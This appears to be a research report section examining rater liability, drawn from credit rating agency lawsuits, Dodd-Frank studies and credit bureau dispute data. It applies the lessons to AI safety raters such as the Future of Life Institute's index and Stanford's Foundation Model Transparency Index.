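Suppose a rater sells an insurer a report that calls an AI developer's safeguards strong. The insurer offers the developer a cheap policy, the safeguards fail, and the insurer has to pay $50 million. If the rater had seen the safeguards fail a test and hidden the result, the insurer could sue for fraud. Fraud is making a false statement to get someone to act on it, while knowing it is false or not caring whether it is true.

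If the rater believed its report but had never looked at the test results, the claim would be negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relied. For this claim, the insurer must also show that the rater owed it a duty of care, which a rater doesn't owe to everyone who reads its work.

The rater would probably argue that "strong" is an opinion, but that may not defeat the claim. In *Ohio Police & Fire Pension Fund v. Standard & Poor's Financial Services* (2012), the Sixth Circuit explained that an insincere opinion can count as a misrepresentation because the speaker has misstated their own belief. A New York judge put the test more broadly, according to PLANADVISER's *Judge Rejects Free Speech Shield for Credit Raters*. Investors can challenge a rating if the agency "does not genuinely and reasonably believe it", or if the rating has no basis in fact.

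California courts go further and may treat a professional's opinion as a statement of fact if the professional claims special knowledge and the listener can reasonably rely on it. The *Milkovich* test for defamation has no such rule, so the same rating could be a protected opinion when the rated company sues but a false statement of fact when a customer sues.

### Ratings for a limited group of buyers

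The first important ruling concerned a structured investment vehicle called Cheyne. Such vehicles sold short-term notes and used the money to buy longer-term assets that paid more interest, including bundles of mortgages. They had to keep selling new notes to repay the old ones. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) gave Cheyne's safest notes the same grade as US government debt, but Cheyne collapsed in August 2007.

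Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and King County, which includes Seattle, had bought Cheyne's notes. According to PLANADVISER, the judge said the agencies earned more than three times their normal fee, and only if they gave the desired ratings. They also received a yearly payment that depended on Cheyne's value, according to Insure Reinsure.

In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley & Co* (2009), Judge Shira Scheindlin dismissed some of the investors' claims but let their fraud claims against the rating agencies proceed. She accepted that people suing over credit ratings usually have to prove actual malice, because ratings are matters of public concern. But she held that this protection didn't cover ratings the agencies supplied to a select group of investors in a private sale. The law professor Jonathan Macey told Claims Journal (2009) that it was as if there had been a fire and the agencies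 had taken money to say there was nothing to worry about.

In 2010, Scheindlin refused to let the investors in this case sue as a class, partly because there were too few of them. The case never reached a jury. In April 2013, shortly before trial, fourteen investors settled with both agencies and Morgan Stanley, which had arranged the notes, according to the investors' law firm, Robbins Geller.

Judge James Browning, a federal judge in New Mexico, took a similar view in a case about mortgage securities from Thornburg, a failed lender. He agreed that the ratings were opinions but held that the First Amendment didn't protect them, according to The D&O Diary's *Court Rejects Rating Agencies' First Amendment Defense* (2011). He based this on the characteristics of the securities and, as Inside Mortgage Finance (2011) notes, on how the agencies had distributed the ratings.

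The most detailed American ruling came from a suit by CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. CalPERS had invested about $1.3 billion in notes from Cheyne and two similar vehicles, and lost at least hundreds of millions of dollars. In *California Public Employees' Retirement System v. Moody's Investors Service, Inc* (2014), the California Court of Appeal decided whether the fund had enough evidence of negligent misrepresentation to continue its suit.

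The agencies argued that a rating is a prediction and so can't misstate a fact. The judges thought these ratings also described the vehicles' present condition, since the agencies continuously monitored the vehicles for a fee. The agencies also knew far more than the buyers. Former employees testified that S&P had set requirements for what the vehicles could hold, and that even Moody's staff could see the holdings only if they needed to.

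CalPERS also had evidence that the ratings lacked a reasonable basis. Ann Rutledge, an expert who had once worked at Moody's, pointed out that the agencies had assumed the vehicles would raise cash by selling their assets if a market freeze stopped them from selling new notes. But the same freeze would make those assets hard to sell, particularly if 28 vehicles were trying to sell hundreds of billions of dollars' worth at once.

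The agencies' disclaimers didn't defeat the claims at this stage. Moody's had told users of its website not to rely on its ratings when making investment decisions. The judges said this didn't answer the accusation that the agencies had no reasonable grounds for the ratings. Moody's chief executive had also told Congress that buyers of such products lacked the public information to form their own views, which made it easier to argue that investors had reasonably relied on the ratings.

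The judges agreed that California's anti-SLAPP law covered the ratings, but they still let the case continue because CalPERS had shown a sufficient chance of winning. They thought it too early to rule on the First Amendment defence because the agencies had also posted the ratings on public websites, which left a factual dispute about how private the ratings were. According to Fortune, Moody's settled for $130 million in 2016, so no jury decided whether it had been negligent.

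### When the group is too large

The Sixth Circuit rejected a similar claim by five Ohio public pension funds, which had bought 308 mortgage-backed securities with top ratings and lost an estimated $457 million. Ohio law limits the duty of care to a small, foreseeable group. Anyone could have bought 254 of the securities, so the judges held that the agencies owed no such duty to buyers of those securities.

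The other 54 securities were open only to institutions with at least $100 million in investments. The judges thought even this group was too large, because it contained thousands of investors. The California judges thought such a group could be limited enough, because the agencies knew who would use the ratings and for what type of purchase. California's approach seems fairer to a buyer who needs the rating to decide on such a purchase, but it could make a careless rater liable to thousands of buyers.

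The Ohio funds' complaint was also weaker. It alleged that the agencies used outdated models and relaxed their standards to win business, but didn't connect these practices to any particular rating. The Sixth Circuit called ratings predictive opinions, as it had when Compuware sued Moody's, and found no facts suggesting that the agencies disbelieved the ones in question. It contrasted the complaint with the Abu Dhabi case, where the investors had described what the agencies knew about a single investment vehicle. The evidence therefore partly explains the different results, though the courts also disagree about the law.

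### A rating on trial in Australia

An Australian judge examined how S&P had rated an investment product and found that no reasonably competent agency could have given it that rating. The product was a ten-year bet on the cost of insuring large companies' debts against default. It gave investors up to 15 times the exposure that their money would normally buy, and after a loss it could increase its bets to try to recover the money.

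The bank ABN Amro invented the product and hired S&P to rate it. The product could get a AAA rating only if it failed in fewer than about 728 of 100,000 computer simulations. According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* (2012), the bank knew roughly how S&P would run the simulations and worked out which assumptions would produce a AAA rating.

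One assumption concerned the market's volatility, meaning how sharply its prices moved. The bank told S&P in writing five times that volatility had averaged 15%, when the true figure was about 28%. S&P believed the bank, though it could easily have calculated the figure itself. Justice Jagot found that S&P could not rationally have assigned a AAA rating without this mistake.

S&P made other choices that favoured the product. It assumed that one important price would stay low for a year. If it had assumed two years, the product would have failed the AAA test. When S&P rated the version at issue in the case, it used a month-old market price. With the current price, that version would have failed even under the other generous assumptions.

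Thirteen local councils bought the product in 2006 and 2007, and it soon lost more than 90% of its value, according to Greenacre and O'Connor's *Federal Court Awards Damages in Decision Against Credit Rating Agency*. Douglas-Henry, Saunders and Hans (2012) put the councils' losses at about A$30 million and describe the ruling as the first to hold an agency liable for negligently giving such a product a AAA rating. All three appeal judges agreed in 2014 that S&P had breached a duty of care to the investors and misled them, according to Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014).

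Justice Jagot found S&P at fault because it left a basic fact unchecked and chose assumptions it couldn't justify, not simply because its forecast turned out badly. She accepted that competent agencies could reasonably choose different assumptions, as long as they tested both normal and difficult conditions. The law firm CMS adds that investors who can assess a risk themselves, or pay someone to do so, would find it much harder to win such a case.

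AI raters also depend on information from companies that want a good result. The Future of Life Institute warns readers that it can't verify what companies tell it. But a rater that repeated a developer's figure as its own finding, when it could have checked it quickly, would be closer to S&P's position.

### The US government's case against Standard & Poor's

In February 2013 the US Justice Department sued S&P for fraud over its ratings of mortgage-related securities. It used a 1989 law against frauds that affect federally insured banks, and sought about $5 billion. The department focused on S&P's promise that its ratings were independent and objective, and alleged that S&P had let its wish to keep clients influence them.

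S&P argued that these promises were vague boasts on which no sensible investor would rely. The judge disagreed and let the case go ahead. In February 2015 S&P settled for $1.375 billion, half for the federal government and half for 19 states and the District of Columbia. It admitted no violation of law but signed a statement acknowledging that concern for its business relationships had partly influenced when it updated a rating model. It also withdrew its claim that the government had sued to punish it for downgrading US debt in 2011.

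An AI rater may face the same kind of accusation if it promises that funders have no influence on its grades. Even if the grades are opinions, that promise is a claim of fact, and it is false if a funder asked for a change and got one. A rater should therefore make only promises about its independence that its records can support.

### The Lehman ruling and the new statutes

In 2011, the Second Circuit decided whether the rating agencies fitted two definitions in the Securities Act of 1933. Some press reports wrongly presented the decision as a free speech victory for the agencies. Section 11 of the Act lets investors sue certain people, including underwriters, over false statements in the documents for a public sale of securities, without having to prove fraud. Underwriters buy, offer or sell the securities as part of bringing them to the public.

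Investors in mortgage securities argued that the agencies were underwriters because they had helped design the securities. In *In re Lehman Brothers Mortgage-Backed Securities Litigation* (2011), the Second Circuit held that design work isn't enough, because an underwriter has to take part in distributing the securities. It also held that the investors hadn't shown that the agencies controlled the companies issuing the securities. The court said investors could still sue the agencies for fraud under a different law.

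The Second Circuit thought ratings fit more naturally under another section 11 category, the one for experts. A 1981 SEC rule had exempted credit ratings from that category, but section 939G of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act repealed the exemption. Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Declines to Impose Securities Act Liability Against Rating Agencies* (2011) noted that the judges had therefore left open the possibility of expert liability. However, experts are liable only if they consent in writing to being named in the documents, and the agencies refused to consent.

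Section 933 of the Dodd-Frank Act made it easier to begin a securities fraud case against a credit rating agency. Investors can plead a guilty state of mind by alleging facts that strongly suggest the agency knowingly or recklessly failed either to investigate the facts its own method relied on or to have an independent and competent source verify them. S&P's reliance on ABN Amro's volatility figure is the sort of conduct this describes, though investors would still need evidence of recklessness rather than a simple oversight.

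Section 933 also makes agencies' statements subject to the same penalties as statements by auditors and securities analysts, and it stops agencies from using a safe harbour that protects some predictions.

The European Union added article 35a to its credit rating regulation in 2013. It lets an investor or a rated borrower claim damages if an agency breaks one of the rules listed in the regulation, intentionally or with gross negligence, and the breach affects a rating. An investor must also show that it took reasonable care in relying on the rating when it decided to buy, keep or sell. National law defines terms such as gross negligence, so the same conduct could lead to different results in different countries. Article 35a doesn't prevent investors from bringing other claims under national law.

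Sections 933 and 939G and article 35a concern credit ratings, so they don't cover grades for AI safety. Section 11's expert category is broader and includes anyone whose profession gives authority to a statement in the sale documents. If an AI developer sold shares to the public and quoted a safety assessment in those documents with the rater's written consent, investors might be able to sue the rater over a false statement in it. The rater could defend itself by proving that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement.

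### Who pays, who reads and what the rating is for

An AI rater is least exposed to investor lawsuits when it publishes its ratings free to the public. Suppose an investor buys shares in a developer after seeing its grade in the *AI Safety Index*, then loses money when the developer's model causes a disaster. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, had no contract with the investor and didn't know about the purchase. Ohio courts have refused to make newspapers liable to readers for negligent misrepresentation, and an index that anyone can read is similar.

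Even in California, a rater isn't liable just because it could foresee that someone might rely on its work. SaferAI expects in a general way that investors will use its framework scores, which is very different from advising a known buyer on a particular purchase. The First Amendment would probably also help a rater's defence. The California Court of Appeal mentions an Enron case in which a federal judge applied the actual malice rule because the credit rating agencies had published their ratings nationally and Enron's finances were a matter of public concern.

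A rater that sells a report to five insurers is much more exposed to liability. It knows who will read the report and that they will use it to price policies, so a court could easily find that it owes them a duty of care. The damages can also be far larger than the fee. An agency earned between $300,000 and $1 million for rating a typical structured investment vehicle, according to CalPERS's complaint, whereas CalPERS alone invested $1.3 billion. An AI rater can limit its liability to customers by contract, but that limit may not bind an insurer that gets the report from someone else.

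A rater paid by the developer it rates has an added motive to be lenient. Judge Scheindlin observed in the Abu Dhabi case that a conflict of interest alone is typically not enough to show that a rater disbelieved its rating. The fee arrangement matters more when the rater is paid only for a good grade, since that helps explain why it might have ignored a problem. An AI rater that accepts money from developers should charge a fixed fee, due before anyone knows the result.

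A rater that helps a developer earn its grade creates a similar problem. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write G42's framework, which resembles the agencies' work on the securities they rated. But anyone could read the framework, whereas CalPERS's agents couldn't see what the investment vehicles owned. Readers have more reason to depend on a rater's judgement when it relies on secret evidence, as METR partly does, although METR also makes its reviews public.

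Users can prove reliance more easily if they require a minimum grade. CalPERS's investment rules allowed its managers to buy these notes only if their ratings were high enough, and the managers recorded the ratings before each purchase. A government department that bought AI systems only from developers with at least a B would have similar records. If the department used a free index without consulting the rater, the rater could still argue that it had never agreed to guide those purchases. A rater that had signed a contract to grade the department's bidders would find that harder to argue.

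A warning that readers shouldn't rely on a grade offers limited protection if the rater sold the grade for them to rely on. The rater protects itself better by stating what it examined, what it took on trust and when it stopped collecting evidence. If an insurer knew that the rater had read a developer's safety framework but never tested the developer's models, it would struggle to claim that the grade had misled it about how the models behaved.

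## Measured effects of dispute rights and of greater liability

The best data on whether dispute rights, or the threat of a lawsuit, make ratings more accurate in general come from credit reporting and bond ratings. Researchers have measured what happens when people dispute entries in their credit reports, and what happened to bond ratings after Congress made credit rating agencies easier to sue in 2010. Individual lawsuits can't answer the general question, because each one settles only whether one rater wronged one person or company.

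### A thousand people check their credit reports

In 2003 Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to study how accurate credit reports are. For its main study, which it sent to Congress in December 2012, the FTC recruited 1,001 people who matched the general public in demographics and credit scores. Each participant worked with a trained helper, and they reviewed a total of 2,968 reports from the three national bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion).

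If participants found a possible error that could affect their credit, the researchers encouraged them to dispute it through the ordinary legal process. Afterwards the researchers obtained new copies of the reports and compared them with the old ones. If a bureau had changed anything, the company that develops FICO credit scores calculated a new score. Maneesha Mithal, an FTC official, gave the main results to a Senate subcommittee:

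| Result | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed a possible error that could affect their credit | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one credit report changed | 206 | 21% |
| Had a credit score change | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | about 50 | 5% |

Lenders sort borrowers into risk tiers and charge the riskier ones more, so an error had probably made borrowing more expensive for the people in the last row. About one participant in 20 had a score change by more than 25 points, and only one in 250 by more than 100.

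Even a large change in one credit score may not affect a loan, because some lenders use the average or the middle of three scores. In *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies on Measuring the Accuracy*, Turner, Varghese and colleagues (2013) point out that 4.1% of participants had at least one score change by 30 points or more, but only 1.6% had their average score change by that much.

### What counts as a corrected error

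The FTC treated any change to a credit report as confirmation of an error, but some furnishers change an entry whenever someone disputes it, whatever their own records show. If 40 of the 206 successful participants had removed debts they actually owed, the share with a genuine error would fall from 21% to 17%. Other furnishers trust their own records even when the consumer has bank statements that contradict them, which would make the FTC's figure too low. Turner and colleagues say nobody knows which practice is more common, and that finding out would take detailed audits.

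Of the 262 people who filed disputes, 206 (79%) won some change, but this rate counts a person who disputed five entries and won on one as a success. In 2015 the FTC published a follow-up survey of 121 participants who had at least one unresolved dispute. Only 56 people in the original study had won nothing, so at least 65 of the 121 must have won one dispute and lost another.

"Unresolved" here means only that the bureau disagreed with the person, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC continues to press concerns about credit report accuracy in follow-up report* (2015) explains. When the FTC asked again, 37 of the 121 accepted that the entry had been right. The other 84 still thought that at least some of the disputed information was wrong, though 42 of them planned to give up. The survey didn't check these beliefs, so the bureaus may have been right to refuse some or all of the 84. If all 84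 were right, the bureaus had left an error in place for about a third of the people who filed disputes.

The FTC also looked for negative entries that the bureaus had removed and later restored. It found two such entries, affecting about 1% of the people whose disputes had led to a change.

The FTC's study can't show how much the right to dispute improves accuracy, because every participant had that right. Neither it nor a similar 2011 study by PERC, a research organisation where Turner and colleagues work, was designed to test the dispute process. The FTC's sample may also be unrepresentative, since only 3.9% of the people it approached took part. Matching participants to the public by age or credit score doesn't remove every difference, such as how much they worried about mistakes.

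People have little reason to dispute errors in their favour, so the study can't measure how many reports are too favourable either. Turner and colleagues suggest planting false entries in credit reports to see how many people notice them, and whether they notice harmful ones more often than helpful ones. An AI safety rater could try this on a draft if it first told the companies that the draft contained some planted errors, and then removed those errors before publication.

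### How many people use the right

Comparing the FTC's study with PERC's suggests that getting people to use a dispute process matters a great deal. PERC's participants, unlike the FTC's, had no study associate to help them, and fewer of those who found errors disputed them. Disputes raised the credit score in 3.1% of the reports PERC examined, compared with 6.6% in the FTC's study. If the PERC participants who found errors but didn't dispute them had done so, and had succeeded as often as those who did, PERC's figure would have been 6.4%. That would explain nearly all of the gap, but it assumes equal success rates, and people with weak cases may have been less likely to dispute.

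Few people dispute their credit reports outside these studies, but this is poor evidence that the reports are accurate. An industry press release, PR Newswire's *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate*, cites a CFPB estimate that between 1.3% and 3.9% of consumers file a dispute, which the industry took as a sign that credit reports are mostly accurate. However, the FTC found errors that a bureau agreed to change in the reports of 21% of its participants. Even if every ordinary dispute concerned a real error, fewer than one in five people with such an error would have disputed it. Similarly, an AI rater that had received two objections to 780 scores would know little about how many of the other 778 were right.

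### Complaints after enforcement weakened

Someone who can't resolve a dispute with a credit bureau can complain to the CFPB. The agency forwards the complaint, requires an answer and publishes how the company closed the case. A company can close a case with relief, such as a changed entry, or with only an explanation. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, analysed these records up to February 2026.

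Under the Biden administration, the rate of relief had risen to about ten times its 2020 level. After the CFPB issued its 2022 guidance, the bureaus began answering complaints more individually. In February 2025, the White House official Russell Vought took over the agency and ordered it to stop nearly all its work. Under him, it froze investigations and tried to dismiss most of its staff.

Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the customer's favour in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax, which had agreed to a consent order with the CFPB days before the change of administration, had no similar decline.

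Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, was one of the people who complained. Her credit score had dropped by about 85 points because of a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. She disputed it twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB in June 2025, but all three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers. In December she sent another dispute by certified mail, with a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she wasn't responsible. TransUnion replied by postcard that it didn't believe the dispute had come from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026.

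Investigating disputes properly takes staff, and the credit bureaus have few. In 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers to respond to disputes covering 38 million items. If every item had needed a person's attention, each worker would have had about 32 seconds per item over a 2,000-hour year. Software handles much of the work, and TransUnion told ProPublica that it has since added staff, though it wouldn't say how many. AI raters have far fewer facts to check. If companies disputed all 780 of SaferAI's scores and each took an hour to check, the work would take one person about 20 weeks, which is a serious burden for a small nonprofit but possible.

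### The credit bureaus' explanation

The bureaus say many complaints are illegitimate and blame credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative entries, including accurate ones. TransUnion says it now sends third-party complaints that lack enough documentation to an internal channel. Experian told ProPublica that it investigates all legitimate complaints, but didn't answer specific questions about the fall in relief it grants.

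Berry (2026), in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, reports that the CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024. The total covers all financial products, but the great majority of complaints are about the three credit bureaus. If all the extra complaints were without merit and the bureaus granted relief to the same number of people as before, a relief rate of 20% would fall to about 10%.

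Growth in complaints could explain a fall the size of TransUnion's, but not Experian's, because complaints would have had to grow about twentyfold to reduce the share ending in relief from 20% to below 1%. Unless its own complaints grew far faster than the total, Experian must also have granted relief to far fewer people. Some of the complaints that no longer led to relief may have come from credit repair firms whose complaints Experian used to accept. But the CFPB and a House subcommittee have both found that the bureaus' methods for identifying third-party complaints were too broad and led them to dismiss legitimate ones.

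### Did the consent order make the difference?

The CFPB issued its order against Equifax after finding that the company had ignored documents people sent with their disputes, let deleted errors back into credit reports and sent confusing letters about its investigations. The order requires Equifax to improve its website for disputes, avoid relying on faulty information from creditors and stop automatically dismissing repeat complaints. It gave Equifax about a year to make many of these changes and requires it to comply for five years after that.

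Equifax handles about 765,000 disputes a month, according to NBC New York's *CFPB fines Equifax $15 million for errors on credit reports*. The fine equals about $1.60 per dispute for one year's disputes, and the CFPB said the failings went back to at least October 2017. If the CFPB's order changed how Equifax behaved, the years of supervision probably mattered more than the fine.

The three bureaus are useful to compare because they do the same work under the same law and probably receive many of the same complaints. If the volume of bad complaints alone had driven relief down, Equifax's rate should have fallen too. The CFPB had approved a similar action against TransUnion in July 2024 but never brought it, and settlement talks ended soon after the change of administration. TransUnion's record is therefore a rough guide to what Equifax might have done without an order.

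Still, this comparison covers three companies, only one of which was under an order. The order didn't specifically mention complaints sent through the CFPB, so any effect on them would have been indirect. Equifax may also have had a different policy on third-party complaints. And Experian still faced the threat of legal penalties while its relief rate collapsed, because the CFPB's suit over its handling of disputes was ongoing. Perhaps Experian expected little to come of a suit by a weakened agency.

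Equifax also faced pressure from private lawyers over a coding error that led it to send out wrong credit scores for three weeks in 2022. *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (Manins, 2026) describes a $100 million settlement covering around 4 million people, which the lawyers called by far the largest class settlement under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. In October 2026 the settlement was still only proposed, and Equifax denied wrongdoing, according to KIRO 7's *Equifax agrees to proposed $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026). The settlement is more than six times the CFPB's penalty, but it is an unlikely reason for Equifax to keep granting relief on other complaints, because the case concerned wrong scores.

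A bigger problem is that a bureau can raise its relief rate without becoming more accurate, by deleting true debts, and a bureau under supervision might do so to avoid trouble. Some of the increase before 2025 could have come from such deletions, and some of the later fall could reflect better screening. The figures also omit disputes that people send straight to a bureau, the results of which aren't public.

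Even so, the share of complaints to Experian that had merit is unlikely to have fallen from nearly 20% in 2024 to only 1% in 2025. The Act gave people the same rights in both years. The best explanation is that how readily the bureaus granted relief depended heavily on whether anyone was overseeing them, though it is less certain that the consent order itself protected Equifax's customers. An AI rater's voluntary promise to hear disputes is weaker than a bureau's legal duty, since no regulator enforces it. Outsiders could at least notice if the rater stopped keeping its promise, provided it published every dispute and its response.

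### Rating agencies refuse to be named

The credit rating agencies kept one new liability rule from ever applying to them by refusing to be named as experts in sale documents. The major agencies announced this in the week before the rule took effect on July 22, 2010.

This created an immediate problem for asset-backed securities, which pay investors from a pool of debts such as car loans. If a sale depended on the securities getting a certain rating, another SEC rule required the seller to disclose that rating in the documents, which the seller couldn't do without the rating agency's consent.

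Ford's lending company was about to sell $1.08 billion of securities backed by car loans, but the sale stalled when Standard & Poor's, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS withdrew their ratings from offering documents (American Banker, *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*). On the day the rule took effect, the SEC's staff announced that sellers could leave out the ratings for six months (Cross, 2010, *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market*), and Ford's sale went ahead.

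The waiver was meant to give everyone time to adapt, but the rating agencies still refused to consent. In November the SEC (2010) extended it "pending further notice", because public sales of these securities would otherwise have stopped. It was still in place more than 11 years later, when Americans for Financial Reform asked the SEC to withdraw it (*Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit*, 2022).

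The agencies won because the SEC needed the market to keep working more than the agencies needed their ratings to appear in the documents. The Massachusetts attorney general thought the SEC had given in too quickly, arguing that it had other options, such as recognising new rating agencies willing to accept liability (Hamilton, 2011). That might have worked, or it might have kept the market closed for months. The SEC acted so fast that nobody found out whether the large agencies would have backed down.

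The disruption did not affect corporate bonds because, as Cross explained, different rules governed their sale. But the agencies also refused to allow their ratings in the documents for new corporate bonds. The law was meant to make ratings more reliable, but it led to their removal from the documents where false statements carry the heaviest penalties.

A government could make the same mistake with AI if it required developers to include an independent safety grade in their share sale documents and made the rater liable for any error. The Future of Life Institute could refuse to let developers use its grades in those documents and continue publishing them on its website. Developers would then have to find a rater willing to take the risk, or ask the government for a waiver.

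### Bond ratings after Dodd-Frank

The Dodd-Frank Act also made it easier for investors to begin a fraud case against a rating agency and gave the SEC more power to punish one. An agency couldn't avoid these provisions by withholding its consent. Dimitrov and colleagues examined how the provisions affected ratings of US corporate bonds, excluding those issued by financial companies. They compared 18,606 rating announcements from January 2006 to July 21, 2010 with 8,019 from then until May 2012.

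Once the researchers allowed for things like a company's profits, debts and the volatility of its shares, they found that the agencies had become harsher after the law. Without those adjustments, ratings improved. The average rose from BB+, the highest junk rating, to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade one. False warnings, which the researchers defined as junk ratings on bonds that didn't default within a year, fell from 45% of announcements to 39%. But the economy was recovering over the same period, and companies' finances were getting stronger.

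They also expected the effect to be largest where Moody's and Standard & Poor's faced the least competition from Fitch, since those agencies had more future profit to lose from a damaged reputation. The results fit:

| Change after the law | All industries | Quarter with the smallest Fitch share |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a junk rating | 1.19 times as high | 2.27 times as high |
| Odds of a false warning | 1.84 times as high | 8.21 times as high |
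| Average fall in bond price after a downgrade | smaller by 0.37 percentage points | smaller by 1.08 percentage points |
| Average fall in share price after a downgrade | smaller by 1.21 percentage points | smaller by 2.98 percentage points |

The last two rows matter most because they measure whether downgrades gave investors new information. Bond prices fell by an average of 1.02% around a downgrade before the law and 0.65% after it, which suggests that investors had started to give the agencies' warnings less weight. Their reaction to upgrades didn't change significantly. If the law had made agencies more careful, both upgrades and downgrades should have become more informative.

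The figures for false warnings deserve less weight. A junk rating means that a bond is risky, not that it will default within a year, and most junk bonds don't. Almost any increase in junk ratings therefore produces more "false warnings", even if the agencies have judged the risk correctly. Dimitrov and colleagues admit that their definition is stringent. They got similar results when they waited two years for a default and counted only bonds rated B+ or lower, but even those bonds usually don't default.

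The study also couldn't detect the benefit Congress wanted. None of the investment-grade bonds in the sample defaulted within a year, before or after the law, so the number of missed failures couldn't fall. Similarly, a study could judge a stricter AI rater only by how many careful companies it criticised if no company it had praised caused a disaster during the period studied. The study of the law didn't cover ratings of mortgage securities, which did the most damage in the financial crisis. The law may have affected those ratings differently.

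### Other explanations for the harsher ratings

The recession might have made rating agencies stricter in 2010 even without Dodd-Frank, because their mistakes had embarrassed them. Dimitrov and colleagues repeated their analysis around the 2001 recession and found that ratings became lower and false warnings more common then too, which weakens the case that Dodd-Frank caused the overall change.

But after 2001 the change was unrelated to Fitch's market share, and share prices reacted to downgrades about as much as before. The later pattern also strengthened as the law came closer to passing. In industries with little competition from Fitch, the estimated effect on ratings more than doubled when the researchers moved the starting date from July 2009, when the first version of the bill appeared, to July 2010. So the law probably affected the agencies, though by how much is uncertain.

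Dodd-Frank increased liability but also told regulators to stop relying on credit ratings in their own rules, which makes the weaker market reactions harder to interpret. Investors might care less about a downgrade to junk if it no longer had regulatory consequences. Most of the rule changes came near or after the end of the study, but investors could anticipate them. However, the rule changes wouldn't easily explain why reactions weakened so much more in industries where Fitch provided little competition.

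*The Game Changer* (2021) provides some evidence from companies that Moody's and Standard & Poor's placed on opposite sides of the boundary between junk and investment grade. Such a company could pay for a third rating, usually from Fitch, in the hope of being classed as investment grade. After Dodd-Frank, companies near the boundary were less likely to do this, and a third rating had much less effect on their borrowing costs. The third rating became less informative, as in the study by Dimitrov and colleagues, but this was partly beneficial because companies had less to gain from shopping for a favourable rating.

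The most favourable evidence comes from Ahmed, Wang and Xu (2024), who found in *An empirical analysis of the effects of the Dodd–Frank Act* that companies' financial fundamentals explained their credit ratings significantly better after the law. They had predicted this, reasoning that agencies facing lawsuits and closer supervision would rely more on numbers they could verify. An investor who wants consistent ratings might welcome this change.

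Both findings could be right. If agencies base their ratings more closely on published accounts, the ratings become easier to defend, but investors learn less from a downgrade. An AI rater under legal threat might likewise give more weight to whether a company has published a safety framework, which anyone can verify, and less to whether the company's safeguards would work, which takes judgement. Its grades would then contain fewer provable errors but be less useful.

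Harsher ratings also changed what companies did. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd–Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Sharma, Adhikari and colleagues, 2022) found that low-rated companies, for which another downgrade would be costly, cut their borrowing and investment compared with similar unrated companies. *The Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Acquisition Activity* (2025) found that companies became choosier about acquisitions. They made fewer, but investors reacted better to them and the buyers were more likely to get a rating upgrade later. The caution therefore seems to have been partly useful, though it may also have prevented some good investments.

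Dimitrov and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Cheng and Neamtiu, who found that credit ratings became more accurate and less volatile, and downgrades more timely, after Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. That law followed the collapse of Enron, which had embarrassed the rating agencies. It ordered the SEC to study the agencies but, unlike the Dodd-Frank Act, didn't make them easier to sue. The comparison is rough, because the two laws followed different crises. But it suggests that public scrutiny can make a rater more careful without giving it the same reason to protect itself with harsh ratings.

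## What AI raters' own records show about corrections

Most of the evidence on how AI raters handle objections comes from Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its researchers show every company its draft scores and then report how much the scores changed. The Future of Life Institute publishes much of the evidence behind its grades, but its recent editions don't describe any way for companies to object before release. METR shows companies what it plans to publish, under terms that let them withhold some of the evidence.

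### Ten points from seventy objections

For the first edition, in 2023, Stanford CRFM scored ten companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company disclosed the size of its model. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and then settled any disagreements. CRFM sent each company its 100 scores, with the source and reasoning for each, and gave it two business weeks to reply.

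All ten companies replied, and eight contested particular scores. Together, those eight contested 70 scores and gained a net ten points, or one point for every seven objections. The average score of all ten companies rose from about 36 to 37.

The researchers counted only information that was public by September 15, 2023, so a company couldn't gain a point by publishing something after it saw its draft score. It could gain one only by showing that the researchers had overlooked or misread something, or by persuading them to interpret an indicator differently. The ten points are therefore the best available estimate of how many mistakes companies have found in an AI rating before release. The estimate is rough because the researchers may have conceded some points on matters of judgement, and because a few scores could have fallen even though the net change was a gain.

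Stanford CRFM explains that many objections came from misunderstandings about what an indicator meant or why the company had lost the point, so the researchers clarified some definitions. Clearer definitions also help companies that never objected, but a count of changed scores doesn't include this benefit.

But the researchers were judging objections to their own work. They had promised to keep the correspondence private, so outsiders can't tell which objections succeeded or whether the researchers were right to reject the rest. Privacy probably made companies more willing to write frankly. The researchers also encouraged each company to publish a response to its scores, which would have made at least some of the disagreement public.

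### When companies can add new evidence

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, used the same 100 indicators but asked each company to submit a report covering every indicator instead of searching for the evidence themselves. The reports could include information that the companies had never published. This reduced the risk that the researchers would miss something, but it also means that a higher score than before may partly reflect the new method.

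AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed nothing about its carbon emissions in 2023 and received a zero. A few months later, for the 2024 edition, it reported that building its main model had produced 200 to 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and it received a higher score. Both scores were correct, since the company had disclosed more and the researchers had not made a mistake.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
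|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the evidence | The researchers | The companies | Seven companies themselves; the researchers for the other six |
| Time to respond to draft scores | Two business weeks | Several weeks of discussion | One week at first, often followed by longer discussion |
| Average effect | 8.75 scores contested and 1.25 points gained, among the eight companies that objected | New disclosures on 16.6 indicators, worth 14.2 points | Updates on 18.9 indicators and 9.71 points gained |
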